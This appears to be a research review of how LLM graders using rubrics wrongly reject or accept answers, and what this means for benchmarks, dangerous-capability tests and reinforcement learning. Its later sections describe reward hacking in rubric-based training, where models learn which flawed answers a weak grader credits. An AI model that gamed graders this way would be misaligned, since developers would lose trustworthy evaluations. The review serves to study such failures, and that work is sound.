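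The researchers used the planners' verdicts to choose between two prompts. The stricter prompt fails a criterion unless the brief clearly satisfies it, and gives no credit for partial coverage. It agreed with the planners on 78.0% of verdicts (kappa 0.54), against 73.2% (kappa 0.46) for the softer prompt. With the stricter prompt, cases where only the planners gave a fail dropped from 34 to 25, and cases where only the grader did rose from 10 to 11 (own calculation). Strict wording helped because the softer prompt had passed too much. However, the difference in agreement is only eight verdicts, and the counts include the troublesome penalty criteria.

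Changing the grader model had a larger effect. With the strict prompt, Claude Opus 5 passed 51 of the 108 cases that the planners failed, while GPT-5.6 passed 25 (own calculation). On a larger set of 216 briefs, Claude Opus 5 also gave scores about 0.09 higher on average.

### Recommendations for improving websites

*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that simulates visitors to the websites of British banks and fashion retailers and recommends improvements, such as showing numeric clothing sizes next to letter sizes. GPT-5.4 graded whether each recommendation would make a non-trivial difference to the type of visitor being simulated. Three annotators answered the same question about 43 recommendations.

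The grader accepted 43% of the recommendations that people rejected. Chowdhury and colleagues then told it to "BE VERY HARSH" and to reject a recommendation unless three human annotators would all accept it, and kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.48. With only 43 recommendations, a few changed verdicts could produce this improvement. The annotators also disagreed considerably at first. Their kappa was 0.38, and it rose to 0.72 after they discussed their verdicts.

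The paper does not give the grader's error rates after the change, but there are signs that the instruction made it too strict:

- It asks for unanimous acceptance, while the researchers compared the grader with the annotators' majority vote.
- The instructed grader accepted 78% of high-priority recommendations, 40% of medium-priority ones and 3% of low-priority ones. The corresponding figures for the annotators' unanimous ratings were 89%, 59% and 38%, although the two sets of recommendations may differ.
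- When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, kappa rose to 0.59 even though the new grader accepted more, including 64% of the system's recommendations in the main comparison instead of 45%.

### What could decide the direction of the error

The table compares these results with the strict cases from Chao and colleagues and Hu and colleagues. Some of the figures are own calculations.

| What the grader judged | Accepted by people | Grader given the relevant facts? | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted |
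|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans after a user's circumstances changed | 53% | Yes | 17% | 0% |
| Remembered facts in group-chat replies | 43% | Yes | 33% | 0% |
| Planning briefs, ordinary criteria | 40% | Yes | 20% | 16% |
| Computer tasks (Claude Opus 4.8) | 43% | No | 9% | 11% |
| Website recommendations, original prompt | Not reported | No | Not reported | 43% |
| Feedback on programs, typical grader | 92% | No | Under 4% | Over 75% |

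The grader model has the best experimental support as an explanation for whether grading is too strict or too lenient. Sun et al. and *MA-Bench* both changed the model while keeping the prompt and answers the same, and the balance of errors changed substantially. But the balance can also vary by task for the same model. GPT-5.4 was balanced on computer tasks and lenient on website recommendations, while GPT-5.6 was strict on group chats and balanced on the ordinary criteria for planning briefs.

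Experiments with small samples also suggest that the prompt's wording affects how often the grader agrees with people. Stricter wording improved agreement in both studies that tried it, but the grader in each had been too lenient, so these results give no reason to expect the same wording to help a grader that already rejects too much.

**Access to the relevant facts** could explain the pattern in the table, but none of these studies tested this. A grader that is given the fact an answer should reflect can reject an answer that lacks it. A grader without the facts has to find the error itself, and may accept the answer if it misses it. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) also fits this pattern. Its grader checks replies from agents working in business software against criteria written for each task. Two human raters agreed on 96 verdicts, and the grader differed from them on four of these, each time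 failing a reply that both had passed.

However, a grader that has the facts can still be lenient. Thakur and colleagues gave GPT-4 reference answers, and it still passed about two-thirds of the under-specified answers. The studies in the table also differ in their models, prompts and tasks, any of which could explain the pattern. A proper test would have one grader score the same answers with and without the facts.

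The evidence partly supports the explanation that grading errors depend on what the criterion asks for. Chao and colleagues' grader was much stricter on planning questions than on direct ones, and Hu and colleagues' grader overlooked remembered facts but reported too many mistakes. Each study used a single grader, so a change of model cannot explain these differences. But in the first study the answers differed along with the questions, and in the second the criteria differed in subject as well as type. Neither study graded the same answer against both a statement criterion and an outcome criterion for the same fact.

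The measured error rates also depend on how strict the human raters are, and raters can differ a lot. The annotator whom Hu and colleagues excluded agreed with the other three on only 71–79% of items. None of these studies reports a grader's error rates separately for strict and lenient raters, so the size of this effect is unknown. Giving annotators and graders the same rules can reduce it. Sun and colleagues, for example, told both to fail an agent that gave a correct answer without looking it up.

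**The share of good answers** affects how many errors of each type a grader makes, even if its error rates stay the same. In 100 pieces of programming feedback, the typical grader would make about 4 wrong rejections and 6 wrong acceptances, although it is roughly 19 times as likely to misjudge an invalid piece as a valid one (own calculation). The share also affects how accurate a lenient grader appears. When Sun and colleagues tried their graders on WebArena, a set of web tasks on which most runs fail, the overly lenient ones were less accurate than a rule that fails every run. None of these studies tested whether seeing mostly good or mostly bad answers changes how a grader judges the next one.

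## Why an acceptable answer fails the rubric

Answer B in the commuting example ("Take a taxi") can fail at several points between the writing of the rubric and the final score.

| Cause | How B fails | Type of error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer must state the fact | B does not mention the cast | Rubric error | Follows from the instruction |
| Strict wording | The grader calls B too generic | Grading error | Experiments with mixed results |
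| Comparison with one solution | The reference answer suggests a lift from a colleague | Either | Observed disagreements |
| One tool, format or step required | The rubric asks for a ride-hailing app | Rubric error | An experiment on rubrics that graded no answers |
| Attention to keywords | The grader looks for "cast" or "leg" | Grading error | Examples of wrong verdicts |
| Failing when unsure | The grader cannot tell whether the assistant remembered | Either | Prompt wording only |
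| Combining criteria | One miss among several fails the answer | Multiplies both | Arithmetic |

Strict wording is the only cause with direct experimental support. For most of the others, the evidence is a published prompt or a few wrong verdicts, which can show how an error arises but not how often it occurs.

### Requiring the answer to state the fact

Hu and colleagues tell their grader to credit a remembered fact only if the reply explicitly states it, and add, "Appropriate behaviour without that specific fact is false." B fails under this instruction whether or not a taxi is a good idea. A person following the instruction would also have to fail B, so if B is a good answer, the error is in the rubric.

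The instruction has a sensible purpose, since B alone is weak evidence that the assistant remembered the cast. Mentioning the cast shows that the assistant remembered it, but the assistant could also have remembered it without saying so. Nor does a mention show that the assistant used the fact well. "Cycle in, but keep your cast dry" would earn the credit for remembering, and only another criterion could catch the bad advice.

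How much harm this does depends on the request. One of the benchmark's worked examples asks who will attend an event and who will stay behind. A reply that left out those facts would be useless, so criteria that require stating them are appropriate. The case is less clear for the reminder about tickets and costs, whose rubric gives credit for counting all nine travellers. A reply could give the correct total for nine people without mentioning the number nine. In two of the worked examples, remembered facts account for 7 of the 10 points, so a reply that was consistent with every fact but stated none could score at most 0.3 (own calculation).

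The instruction may also cause grading errors. Its examples of what a reply must state are "a number, name, date, chapter, or key point from an original statement". A grader can look for most of these word for word, but the facts that the grader missed were typically paraphrased. Hu and colleagues' prompt for simple recall questions has a line allowing paraphrases, but their prompt for open-ended requests does not. The published prompts are English summaries of Chinese originals, so the originals may differ less from each other. People checked the grader only on open-ended requests, so there is no way to tell whether the missing line matters.

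Chao and colleagues instead treat the recommendation as evidence of memory. Their reviewers edited the planning questions so that a correct answer would depend on the user's new situation. Under the instructions for writing these questions, choosing a taxi over a bike counts as depending on knowledge of the injury. By that reasoning B should pass, but their grader rejected about one in six acceptable planning answers.

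### Strict wording

The prompt that Chao and colleagues gave their grader contains some clues about why an acceptable answer might fail. A planning answer passes "ONLY IF" the final recommendation fits the user's new situation. It fails if it follows the old situation or is "too generic, vague". The grader must also judge by "the underlying logic, not surface-level word matching".

The clause about vagueness helps a grader reject answer D, which lists every transport option. But "Take a taxi" is short and would suit almost anyone, so a grader could call it generic too. The prompt's general instruction to grade each response on whether it "correctly deduces and respects the hidden updated state" may also cause a problem, because B respects the new situation but shows no deduction. The planning criterion concerns only the recommendation, so a grader that also looks for a deduction is applying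 a stricter test. The grader also reads an explanation of why the new fact overrides the old one, and may look for that explanation in the answer.

The phrase "ONLY IF" is unlikely to be the sole cause, because it appears in the criteria for all three types of question and the grader did not wrongly reject any of the 51 acceptable answers to direct questions. Only the planning criterion contains the clause about vagueness. People applying the same rubric accepted the seven planning answers that the grader rejected, so those rejections are grading errors whichever phrase caused them.

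The request to ignore surface wording did not prevent the false negatives. It could help a grader recognise a paraphrase, but B contains no paraphrase of the cast. A grader can follow the request and still require some sign that the assistant knew. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) uses a similar combination of instructions, with a prompt that calls the grader a "strict rubric verifier" and gives no credit for partial satisfaction, but also tells it to judge meaning instead of keyword overlap.

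Peng and colleagues compared their default prompt with a stricter one that required explicit and complete satisfaction, using six graders on a fifth of their data. On research reports, the strict prompt lowered balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) by 2.5 to 4.0 points for four graders and raised it by at most one point for the other two. On coding agents' work, the changes ranged from a loss of 9.2 points to a gain of 11.8. Strict wording can evidently make grading less accurate, but balanced accuracy does not show whether the losses came from more false negatives. In the study of military planning briefs, the stricter prompt mainly removed wrong passes.

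Different graders also make different errors on the same wording. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. If ambiguous criteria or a badly worded prompt caused most of the errors, the three graders would probably have shared more of them. On coding, GPT-5.4 often treated conditions that were optional or did not apply as requirements. A grader that does this might fail B under the criterion "if the answer suggests driving, it deals with parking", although a taxi passenger does not need to park.

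### Comparing the answer with one solution

A grader may mark down an answer because the answer differs from the solution the grader was given. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, report this happening in a computer science course where students write proofs. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a model-based grader each graded 30 students' solutions to a five-part problem. The model-based grader had the rubric and the instructor's solution. Two copies of o3-mini each chose a level from the rubric, and a third copy picked between their choices.

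| Solution quality | Two teaching assistants agree | Graduate assistant and grader agree | Undergraduate assistant and grader agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five parts | 87% | 67% | 63% |
| Last part only | 93% | 33% | 33% |

The researchers read through the disagreements and found that the grader sometimes gave a lower mark because a student's approach differed considerably from the instructor's. It also required students to write out steps that the course's conventions allowed them to skip. The second problem resembles what happens to B, where the reasoning is sound but unstated.

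The study does not show how much of the disagreement either pattern explains, because it gives no counts and did not test the grader without the instructor's solution. Not all the disagreements are false negatives. The grader often found a real mistake and judged it more severely than the teaching assistants did, and the assistants sometimes missed mistakes. The last part also depended on earlier parts, so some of the gap may come from how graders treated errors carried forward. The model is also much weaker than current ones.

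In the commuting example, suppose the reference answer is to get a lift from a colleague. If the criterion asks only for a suitable way to travel and the grader fails B for suggesting a taxi, that is a grading error. If the rubric itself requires the lift, the error is in the rubric. *Rubricon* reports this second problem in an attempt to improve rubrics automatically. One model compared an answer with an expert's and listed its flaws, and another turned any flaws missing from the rubric into new criteria. The new criteria tended to treat details of the expert's solution as requirements, which risked penalising other valid answers.

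A rubric's author can write a criterion for a task with many valid answers without using a reference answer. For example, "suits someone in a leg cast" covers a taxi, a lift and probably some buses. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that it is impossible to define what an answer to such a task should satisfy without a unique reference. But an author who cannot find a general criterion may well fall back on the details of one good answer. In law, *SoK* lists defensible alternative solutions among the main gaps in the validation of graders, so it is largely unknown how often graders reject them.

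A reference solution cannot explain the misses in the study by Chao and colleagues, because they deliberately gave their grader no reference answer.

### Requiring one tool, format or step

Some criteria require one specific method when several would do. If the rubric requires the answer to recommend a ride-hailing app, compare two routes or give a departure time, B fails even with a perfect grader. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* calls this fault rigidity and lists it as one of nine, along with others such as redundancy and misalignment.

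Criteria that look reasonable can be too rigid. *FrontierScience* gives "Writes the following equation X" as an example of a clear pass-or-fail condition. It is easy to check, but someone who solves the problem another way may never write that equation. Rules about quantity can also penalize acceptable answers. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of under-specified questions to models that read images and text, the grading prompt gives full credit for "various" or "multiple" types only if the answer names at least two, and half credit if it names one. But a user in a hurry may prefer one good option to two.

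The guide to rubric quality tested rigidity experimentally by deliberately damaging 60 expert-written rubrics. Half were for professional tasks and half for tasks on a computer's command line. A model rewrote a share of the criteria to introduce one fault at a time. Five experts simulated by GPT-5.5 then voted on whether each criterion was essential, and the researchers converted the votes into a content validity ratio:

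$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

where *n*ₑ is the number of "essential" votes and *N* the number of experts. The ratio is 1 if all the experts call the criterion essential and −1 if none do. On a subset of 15 tasks, the fitted drop for rigidity implies that each criterion made rigid lost about 1.35 on this scale, or roughly three of its five votes (own calculation).

Experts, or at least simulated ones, can often recognise that a rigid requirement is unnecessary. But the researchers did not grade any answers with the damaged rubrics, so the experiment does not show how many good answers such criteria would reject. A statistical classifier trained on these ratings and other measures also often confused rigid criteria with misaligned ones, so a low rating does not show whether a criterion is too narrow or irrelevant.

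### Attention to keywords

A grader can also give too much weight to particular words. In *Learning to Use AI for Learning*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade 483 prompts that secondary-school students had written to get help from a chatbot. Two researchers graded the same prompts. The model's accuracy ranged from 85% on whether a prompt had a clear purpose to 98% on whether it was relevant to the topic.

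One student's prompt was about revising the water cycle for a geography exam but ended with "Answer in Sanskrit". The model failed it on relevance, on the grounds that the problem was the choice of language and had nothing to do with the water cycle. This judgment was based on one word and ignored the rest of the prompt. The model can also wrongly pass a prompt. Another student asked for the steps to solve a given pair of equations, and the prompt passed the criterion against seeking a direct answer because the student had not asked for the values of x and y.

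Other errors in this study came from adding requirements or mixing up criteria:

- The model failed "I want to know about DNA" for lacking a clear purpose, and wanted the student to say what about DNA. The exercise was for beginners who had only just learned what a cell is, so the researchers considered this too demanding.
- It sometimes failed a prompt on purpose because the student had asked for an answer, which was the subject of a different criterion.
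- It treated background information as a lack of conciseness, although another criterion gave credit for background. A student could therefore lose one criterion by meeting another.

Xiao and colleagues do not report how many errors went in each direction, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But the group-chat grader missed paraphrased facts, which suggests that newer graders still have some trouble with wording.

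A grader that checks for the words "cast", "leg" or "injury" will reject B, which contains none of them. This is a grading error if the criterion requires only a suitable way to travel. The same grader might accept the advice to cycle while keeping the cast dry.

### Failing when unsure

Some prompts tell the grader to reject whatever it is unsure about. *What Users Leave Unsaid* uses the instruction "If uncertain → 0". Its grader must use only the text of the response, without outside knowledge or assumptions, and gives half a point for something the response merely implies.

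These rules are a problem for B even if the criterion is about the outcome. To see that a taxi suits someone in a leg cast, the grader has to know that taxi passengers do not pedal, which is outside knowledge, however trivial. A grader that followed the rules literally could give B full credit only if B included the explanation, so the outcome criterion would in effect become a statement criterion.

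Failing answers when unsure changes the kind of errors a grader makes more than the number. Suppose a grader is unsure about 20 answers, half of which people would accept. If it fails all 20, it makes 10 false negatives and no false positives. If it guesses at random, it makes about 5 of each. It makes about 10 errors either way, but only failing all 20 lowers the average score.

The extra rejections a rule causes are rubric errors if annotators also receive the rule and follow it, and grading errors if only the grader has it.

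A default can favour the answer instead. Hu and colleagues tell their grader to return "false" when uncertain about a penalty criterion, meaning that the reply did not make the mistake. Their grader still reported about twice as many mistakes as people confirmed. A default only helps when the grader detects its own uncertainty, and it may have been confident in these verdicts. Or it may have misinterpreted the format. Some penalty criteria are worded as prohibitions, such as "must not misremember", but "true" still means that the reply broke the prohibition. A grader that took "true" to mean "complied" would deduct points from a good reply. None of these papers compares verdicts with and without a default rule, so the size of its effect is unknown.

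### Combining several criteria

Small error rates add up when an answer has to meet several criteria. If all *k* criteria are required and the grader misses each one independently with probability *m*, an answer that meets them all passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-m)^k$$

If an answer must pass all *k* = 5 criteria, and the grader independently misses each satisfied criterion with probability *m* = 0.10, it accepts 0.90⁵, or 59%, of fully acceptable answers and rejects about four in ten. To accept 90% of them, it would have to miss each criterion only about 2% of the time.

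A pass mark below the maximum makes the score more forgiving. The research problems in *FrontierScience* have rubrics worth ten points, and seven points count as success. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, and the grader never credits a criterion that the answer fails to meet. An answer's chance of passing then depends on how many points it deserves (own calculation):

| Points deserved | Passes if the grader misses 10% | Passes if the grader misses 20% |
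|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 88% |
| 9 | 95% | 74% |
| 8 | 81% | 50% |
| 7 | 48% | 21% |

The pass mark leaves ample room for grading errors on excellent answers, but little on answers that only just deserve to pass. This matters for *FrontierScience*, which calibrated its problems so that a successful solution would earn seven or eight points. The miss rates in the table are illustrative, and the real rubrics are less uniform. Some criteria offer half marks, so a small misjudgement may take off half a point instead of a whole one.

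In a human check by Hu and colleagues, the rubrics had 6.4 criteria on average, and the grader agreed with people on 89.3% of verdicts on individual criteria. If errors were independent and any one of them could change whether a reply passed, the grader and people would agree on the overall result only about 48% of the time (own calculation). They agreed on 88.9% of replies. With a weighted score, some errors can leave the overall result unchanged, and many replies may have been too far from the pass mark for one error to matter.

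Errors may also be correlated, for example if a grader is biased against short answers and marks B down on several criteria at once. The table shows the chance that an answer meeting every criterion passes when the grader wrongly marks 10% of criteria overall as unmet (own calculation).

| How the misses are distributed | All five criteria required | Seven of ten required |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 59% | 99% |
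| Half the criteria missed in a fifth of answers, none in the rest | 81% | 83% |
| All the criteria missed in a tenth of answers, none in the rest | 90% | 90% |

When a grader's misses are correlated, it tends to overlook several criteria that the same answer meets. This causes fewer false rejections if every criterion is required, because the misses fall on fewer answers. It causes more if the pass mark is seven out of ten, because several misses on one answer can push it below the mark. The rejected answers are also mainly of one kind. If they are mainly short, a system that gives brief advice will score worse than an equally good one that explains its advice.

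Some rubrics make the whole score depend on a single criterion. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues studied the grading of German students' answers in economics and medicine in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026). One criterion is whether the student made a serious attempt and stayed on the subject. If a rater answers no, every other criterion receives the lowest value. Human raters answered yes in 94% of cases, so the rule seldom applies, but one false negative on this criterion takes away the student's entire score.

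## Deciding which error costs more

Researchers often call a strict grader conservative, meaning that the true score is probably higher than the reported one. This makes only some conclusions safer. Suppose a grader rejects one in six acceptable answers and accepts no bad ones. A model that gives acceptable answers 60% of the time will score 50%. Researchers can safely conclude from this score that the model succeeds at least half the time, but they would be wrong to conclude that it fails half the time, because it fails only 40% of the time.

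| Claim | Error that makes the claim look better supported than it is |
|---|---|
| This model gives good advice | False positives |
| Models lack this ability | False negatives |
| This model cannot help with something dangerous | False negatives |
| This model rarely misbehaves | False positives (the grader misses misbehaviour) |
| This model often misbehaves | False negatives (the grader flags acceptable answers) |
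| Model A is better than model B | Either, if the error rates differ between the models |

### Benchmarks

False negatives exaggerate any finding that models cannot do something, such as Chao and colleagues' finding that models fail to act on what they remember.

The distortion is worse for better models. With the grader described above, a model that succeeds 90% of the time scores 75%, so its reported failure rate is two and a half times the real one. A perfect model scores 83%, so a benchmark with this grader can seem unsolved long after models have solved it.

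### Tests for dangerous abilities

In a test of a dangerous ability, the grader should accept an answer if it would help someone do harm, so a false negative makes the model look safer than it is. If a developer adds safeguards only when a model scores 55% or more, the model that actually succeeds 60% of the time but scores 50% gets none. Answers like B ("Take a taxi") are a particular concern. An answer that omits a step any trained person would supply is just as useful to that person, but the grader will mark it down if the rubric requires the step.

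RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* describes an automated grader that uses rubrics to score models' instructions for common laboratory procedures. Preliminary work indicated that the grader performed about as well as human experts. But RAND lists how to treat the order of steps among the remaining problems in rubric design, and calls for a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy before anyone draws firm conclusions. That study should report false positives and false negatives separately, because a grader whose errors nearly all lower the score, like the one Hu and colleagues checked, would understate models' dangerous capabilities.

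Developers can also allow for error when they act on a result. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of its higher threshold for chemical and biological risk, but held this judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept an earlier model's biological safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1. The uncertainty applies to the judgement as a whole, not to grader error in particular, but keeping the safeguards limits the harm if the tests understated the model's abilities.

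Outsiders often have little information to check such judgements against. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports with STREAM, a list of what they should disclose about chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on its o3 model fully or partly met only 8 of the 22 applicable criteria for a set of long-form questions.

Comparing a model's scores across question formats can hint at grader error. SecureBio, which tests models' biological knowledge, uses both rubric-graded open answers and questions where the model must select every correct option. If a model does much better on the second format, which needs no model grader, the grader may be too strict, although the formats also test different skills. Experts who check a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability should start with the rejected answers, because every false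 negative is among them.

### Tests for bad behaviour

When the test is for bad behaviour, a strict grader flags too many answers, but many researchers prefer this to missing real problems. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *PersistBench* about assistants that misuse stored facts about a user. In one kind of misuse, which they call cross-domain leakage, a stored fact affects an answer on an unrelated subject, such as when the assistant mentions someone's schooling in reply to a health question. A grader scores each answer from 1 to 5, and 3 or more counts as a failure.

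An annotator scored 52 of these answers. The published precision and recall imply that the grader flagged 8 of the 32 answers the annotator found acceptable and missed 3 of the 20 failures (own calculation). Pulipaka and colleagues consider over-flagging safer because it makes the grader less likely to miss leakage.

That is a good argument for deciding whether an assistant is safe enough to release. But the paper's main finding is that failures are common, with a median failure rate of 53% for leakage, and over-flagging makes that finding less certain. In the checked sample, the grader flagged 48% of answers and the annotator flagged 38%.

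The scoring rule can amplify false alarms, because a model fails an item if the grader flags any one of its three answers. If the grader had an independent 25% chance of wrongly flagging each acceptable answer, a model would fail 58% of the items on which all three of its answers were acceptable (own calculation). The real figure must be far lower for some models, since GPT-5.2 failed only 4% of items. The false alarms are probably concentrated in borderline answers or in certain models' answers, but a sample of 52 is too small to tell.

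The grader over-flagged only some kinds of items. On items about sycophancy, where a stored belief leads the assistant to agree with the user, it flagged 5 of 19 acceptable answers and missed 6 of 31 failures (own calculation), so the errors almost cancel out in the failure rate.

False alarms also do harm if developers act on them. Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving assistants only memories that closely resembled the user's question. The strictest setting cut leakage failures from 50% to 0%, but raised the rate at which assistants failed to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. A developer who believes an inflated leakage rate may filter out memories that users want the assistant to use.

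### Training on rubric scores

Developers also use graders to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same request, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives each answer an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

where *r* is the score and the mean and standard deviation are over the group of answers. Training encourages answers with a positive advantage and discourages those with a negative one. Here is how this would work for the four answers about getting to the office with a leg cast, under a criterion that requires a mention of the cast and under one that correctly separates good answers from bad (own calculation):

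| Answer | Advantage if the answer must mention the cast | Advantage under a correct criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A: Take a taxi, because of your cast | +1.73 | +1 |
| B: Take a taxi | −0.58 | +1 |
| C: Cycle | −0.58 | −1 |
| D: A list of every transport option | −0.58 | −1 |

Under the first criterion, training discourages "Take a taxi" as strongly as it discourages advice to cycle, and the model learns to mention the cast. In this way, false negatives can teach a model to recite expected content. If none of the answers mentions the cast, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the request.

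This harm comes from bias that depends on how an answer is written. A grader that is equally harsh to every answer does not cause it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. If the bias is the same for every answer in a group, subtracting the group's mean score removes it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes a similar point about monitoring. A fixed bias shifts a grader's scores by a constant, so it cannot explain a gap between two graders that widens during training.

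False negatives have the clearest measured effect in mathematics. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a rule-based program that checks a model's final answer against a reference. Of about 226,000 answers that the program rejected, two language models both marked 38.5% as correct. A manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it is not a false negative rate as defined here. The most common causes of these false negatives were words in the answer, formatting and notation.

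During training, the program found no correct answer at all for about 50% of questions in the early stages, while the language models put this figure at 35%. On the other 15%, the model had produced a correct answer but got no credit for it. Xu and colleagues then trained a small language model, TinyV, to re-examine answers that the program had rejected. They trained two models with and without this second check:

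| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, program only | With TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, program only | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

Most of the benefit is on HardVerify-Math, which the researchers built from questions whose answers are hard to check. They also chose training questions on which the program had made false negatives, so the gain on ordinary training data would probably be smaller. The original program scored the other three tests, and its false negatives may have hidden some improvement. Because TinyV sees only rejected answers, it can add false positives but cannot remove any. The results suggest that risking more false positives to reduce false negatives was worthwhile in mathematics.

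**False positives** can become more common during training, because the model learns which bad answers earn credit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they had three frontier models check each criterion for which the model had newly gained credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

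| Grader used in training | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini's errors had looked far less one-sided. According to the majority of the same three models, it wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria on medical answers and wrongly withheld credit on 6.8%. A check on ordinary answers can therefore badly underestimate how many false positives a grader will make once a model has trained against it. The harm also appeared on HealthBench, a separate test, where the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving.

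About a third of the wrong credits arose because the grader treated something as stated when the answer hadn't stated it. This is the opposite of the error that fails B. Telling a grader to be generous about unstated content might let B pass, but in training it could also reward answers that leave out something the user needs.

A better grader did not fix the problem with the rubrics themselves. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of requests when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. In a sample of the rubrics, about 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something. This fits the worry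 that training with rubrics leads models to recite expected content, but Mahmoud and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational, and they used models rather than people as the reference.

### How much rubric noise training tolerates

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, deliberately damaged rubrics before using them to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical requests. These are the results of ordinary rubric-based training on 500 HealthBench conversations that the researchers had kept out of the training data:

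| Rubrics used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 23.4 |
| Original rubrics | 52.0 |
| Contradictory criteria added | 46.8 |
| Vague criteria added | 43.7 |
| Half the criteria removed | 43.2 |
| High-point and low-point criteria swapped | 8.4 |
| Rewards and penalties reversed | 4.3 |

The researchers' own method, which shows the model parts of the rubric while it practises, scored 56.4 with the original rubrics and 48.1 with half the criteria removed.

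The experiment did not vary false negatives directly, but removing a criterion affects training much as a grader that never credits it would. If the two are treated as equivalent, ordinary training kept about 69% of its gain even when the grader missed half of what it should reward (own calculation). This is reassuring about false negatives that affect all answers alike, but it does not apply to a grader that credits a fact only when the answer states it in certain words, because such a grader rewards the wording.

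Zhou and colleagues also found that two graders, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B, agreed equally well with experts (kappa 0.74), but the model trained with Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 48.9 and the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 56.6. Agreement alone was a poor guide to a grader's value in training. Leniency might explain the difference, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited 37.1% of all medical criteria and wrongly withheld credit on only 1.0%. However, the two studies may have used different versions of the model, and neither tested this explanation.

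### Lucky solutions, and the limits of evidence from mathematics

Rubrics can also reduce false positives. A checker that looks only at the final answer to a mathematics problem will accept a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, call such solutions false positives. They trained one model on final answers alone and another on scores from a grader that compared the whole solution with a rubric for that problem.

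On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the share of problems for which the model found at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. "Miracle steps", where the correct result appears without a valid derivation, fell from 175 cases to 50. But errors that did not affect the final answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the rubrics and judged which solutions were sound, although a human check found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model.

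These results may not carry over to advice and plans:

- An unexplained answer to a proof problem is incomplete, but "Take a taxi" can be good advice without an explanation. A rubric that requires the reasoning removes lucky solutions in mathematics and may create false negatives in advice.
- Two correct mathematical answers in different notation have the same content. A model can learn the notation that a checker prefers at little cost to the user, whereas learning to mention every expected fact makes advice longer.
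- Xu and colleagues could identify false negatives almost perfectly because each question had a reference answer. People often disagree about whether a plan is acceptable, so a second grader that rescues rejected plans may let through more bad ones.
- A final-answer checker gives all or nothing, so one false negative removes the whole reward, whereas a weighted rubric usually leaves some of it.

Mang and colleagues also warn that because their grader stays fixed during training, it may undervalue new but valid reasoning as the model improves. This risk seems at least as great for plans, where more approaches can be valid.

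### A rule for borderline answers

When a grader is unsure about an answer, the right verdict depends on the cost of each error. Let *p* be the probability that people would find the answer acceptable, *C*<sub>FP</sub> the cost of accepting a bad answer and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of rejecting a good one. If correct verdicts cost nothing, accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FP</sub> and rejecting has an expected cost of *pC*<sub>FN</sub>. Accepting is cheaper when

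$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

Suppose a grader screens an assistant's advice before the user sees it, and letting bad advice through is four times as harmful as blocking good advice. The grader should accept an answer only if its probability of being acceptable is above 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If the grader gives an answer a 0.6 probability of being acceptable, accepting it has an expected harm of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and rejecting it has an expected harm of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the grader should reject it.

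Now suppose the grader is testing for a dangerous ability, and accepting an answer means counting it as one that works. Missing a working answer is four times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for accepting is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. At the same probability of 0.6, the expected loss is 0.4 for accepting and 2.4 for rejecting, so the grader should accept the answer.

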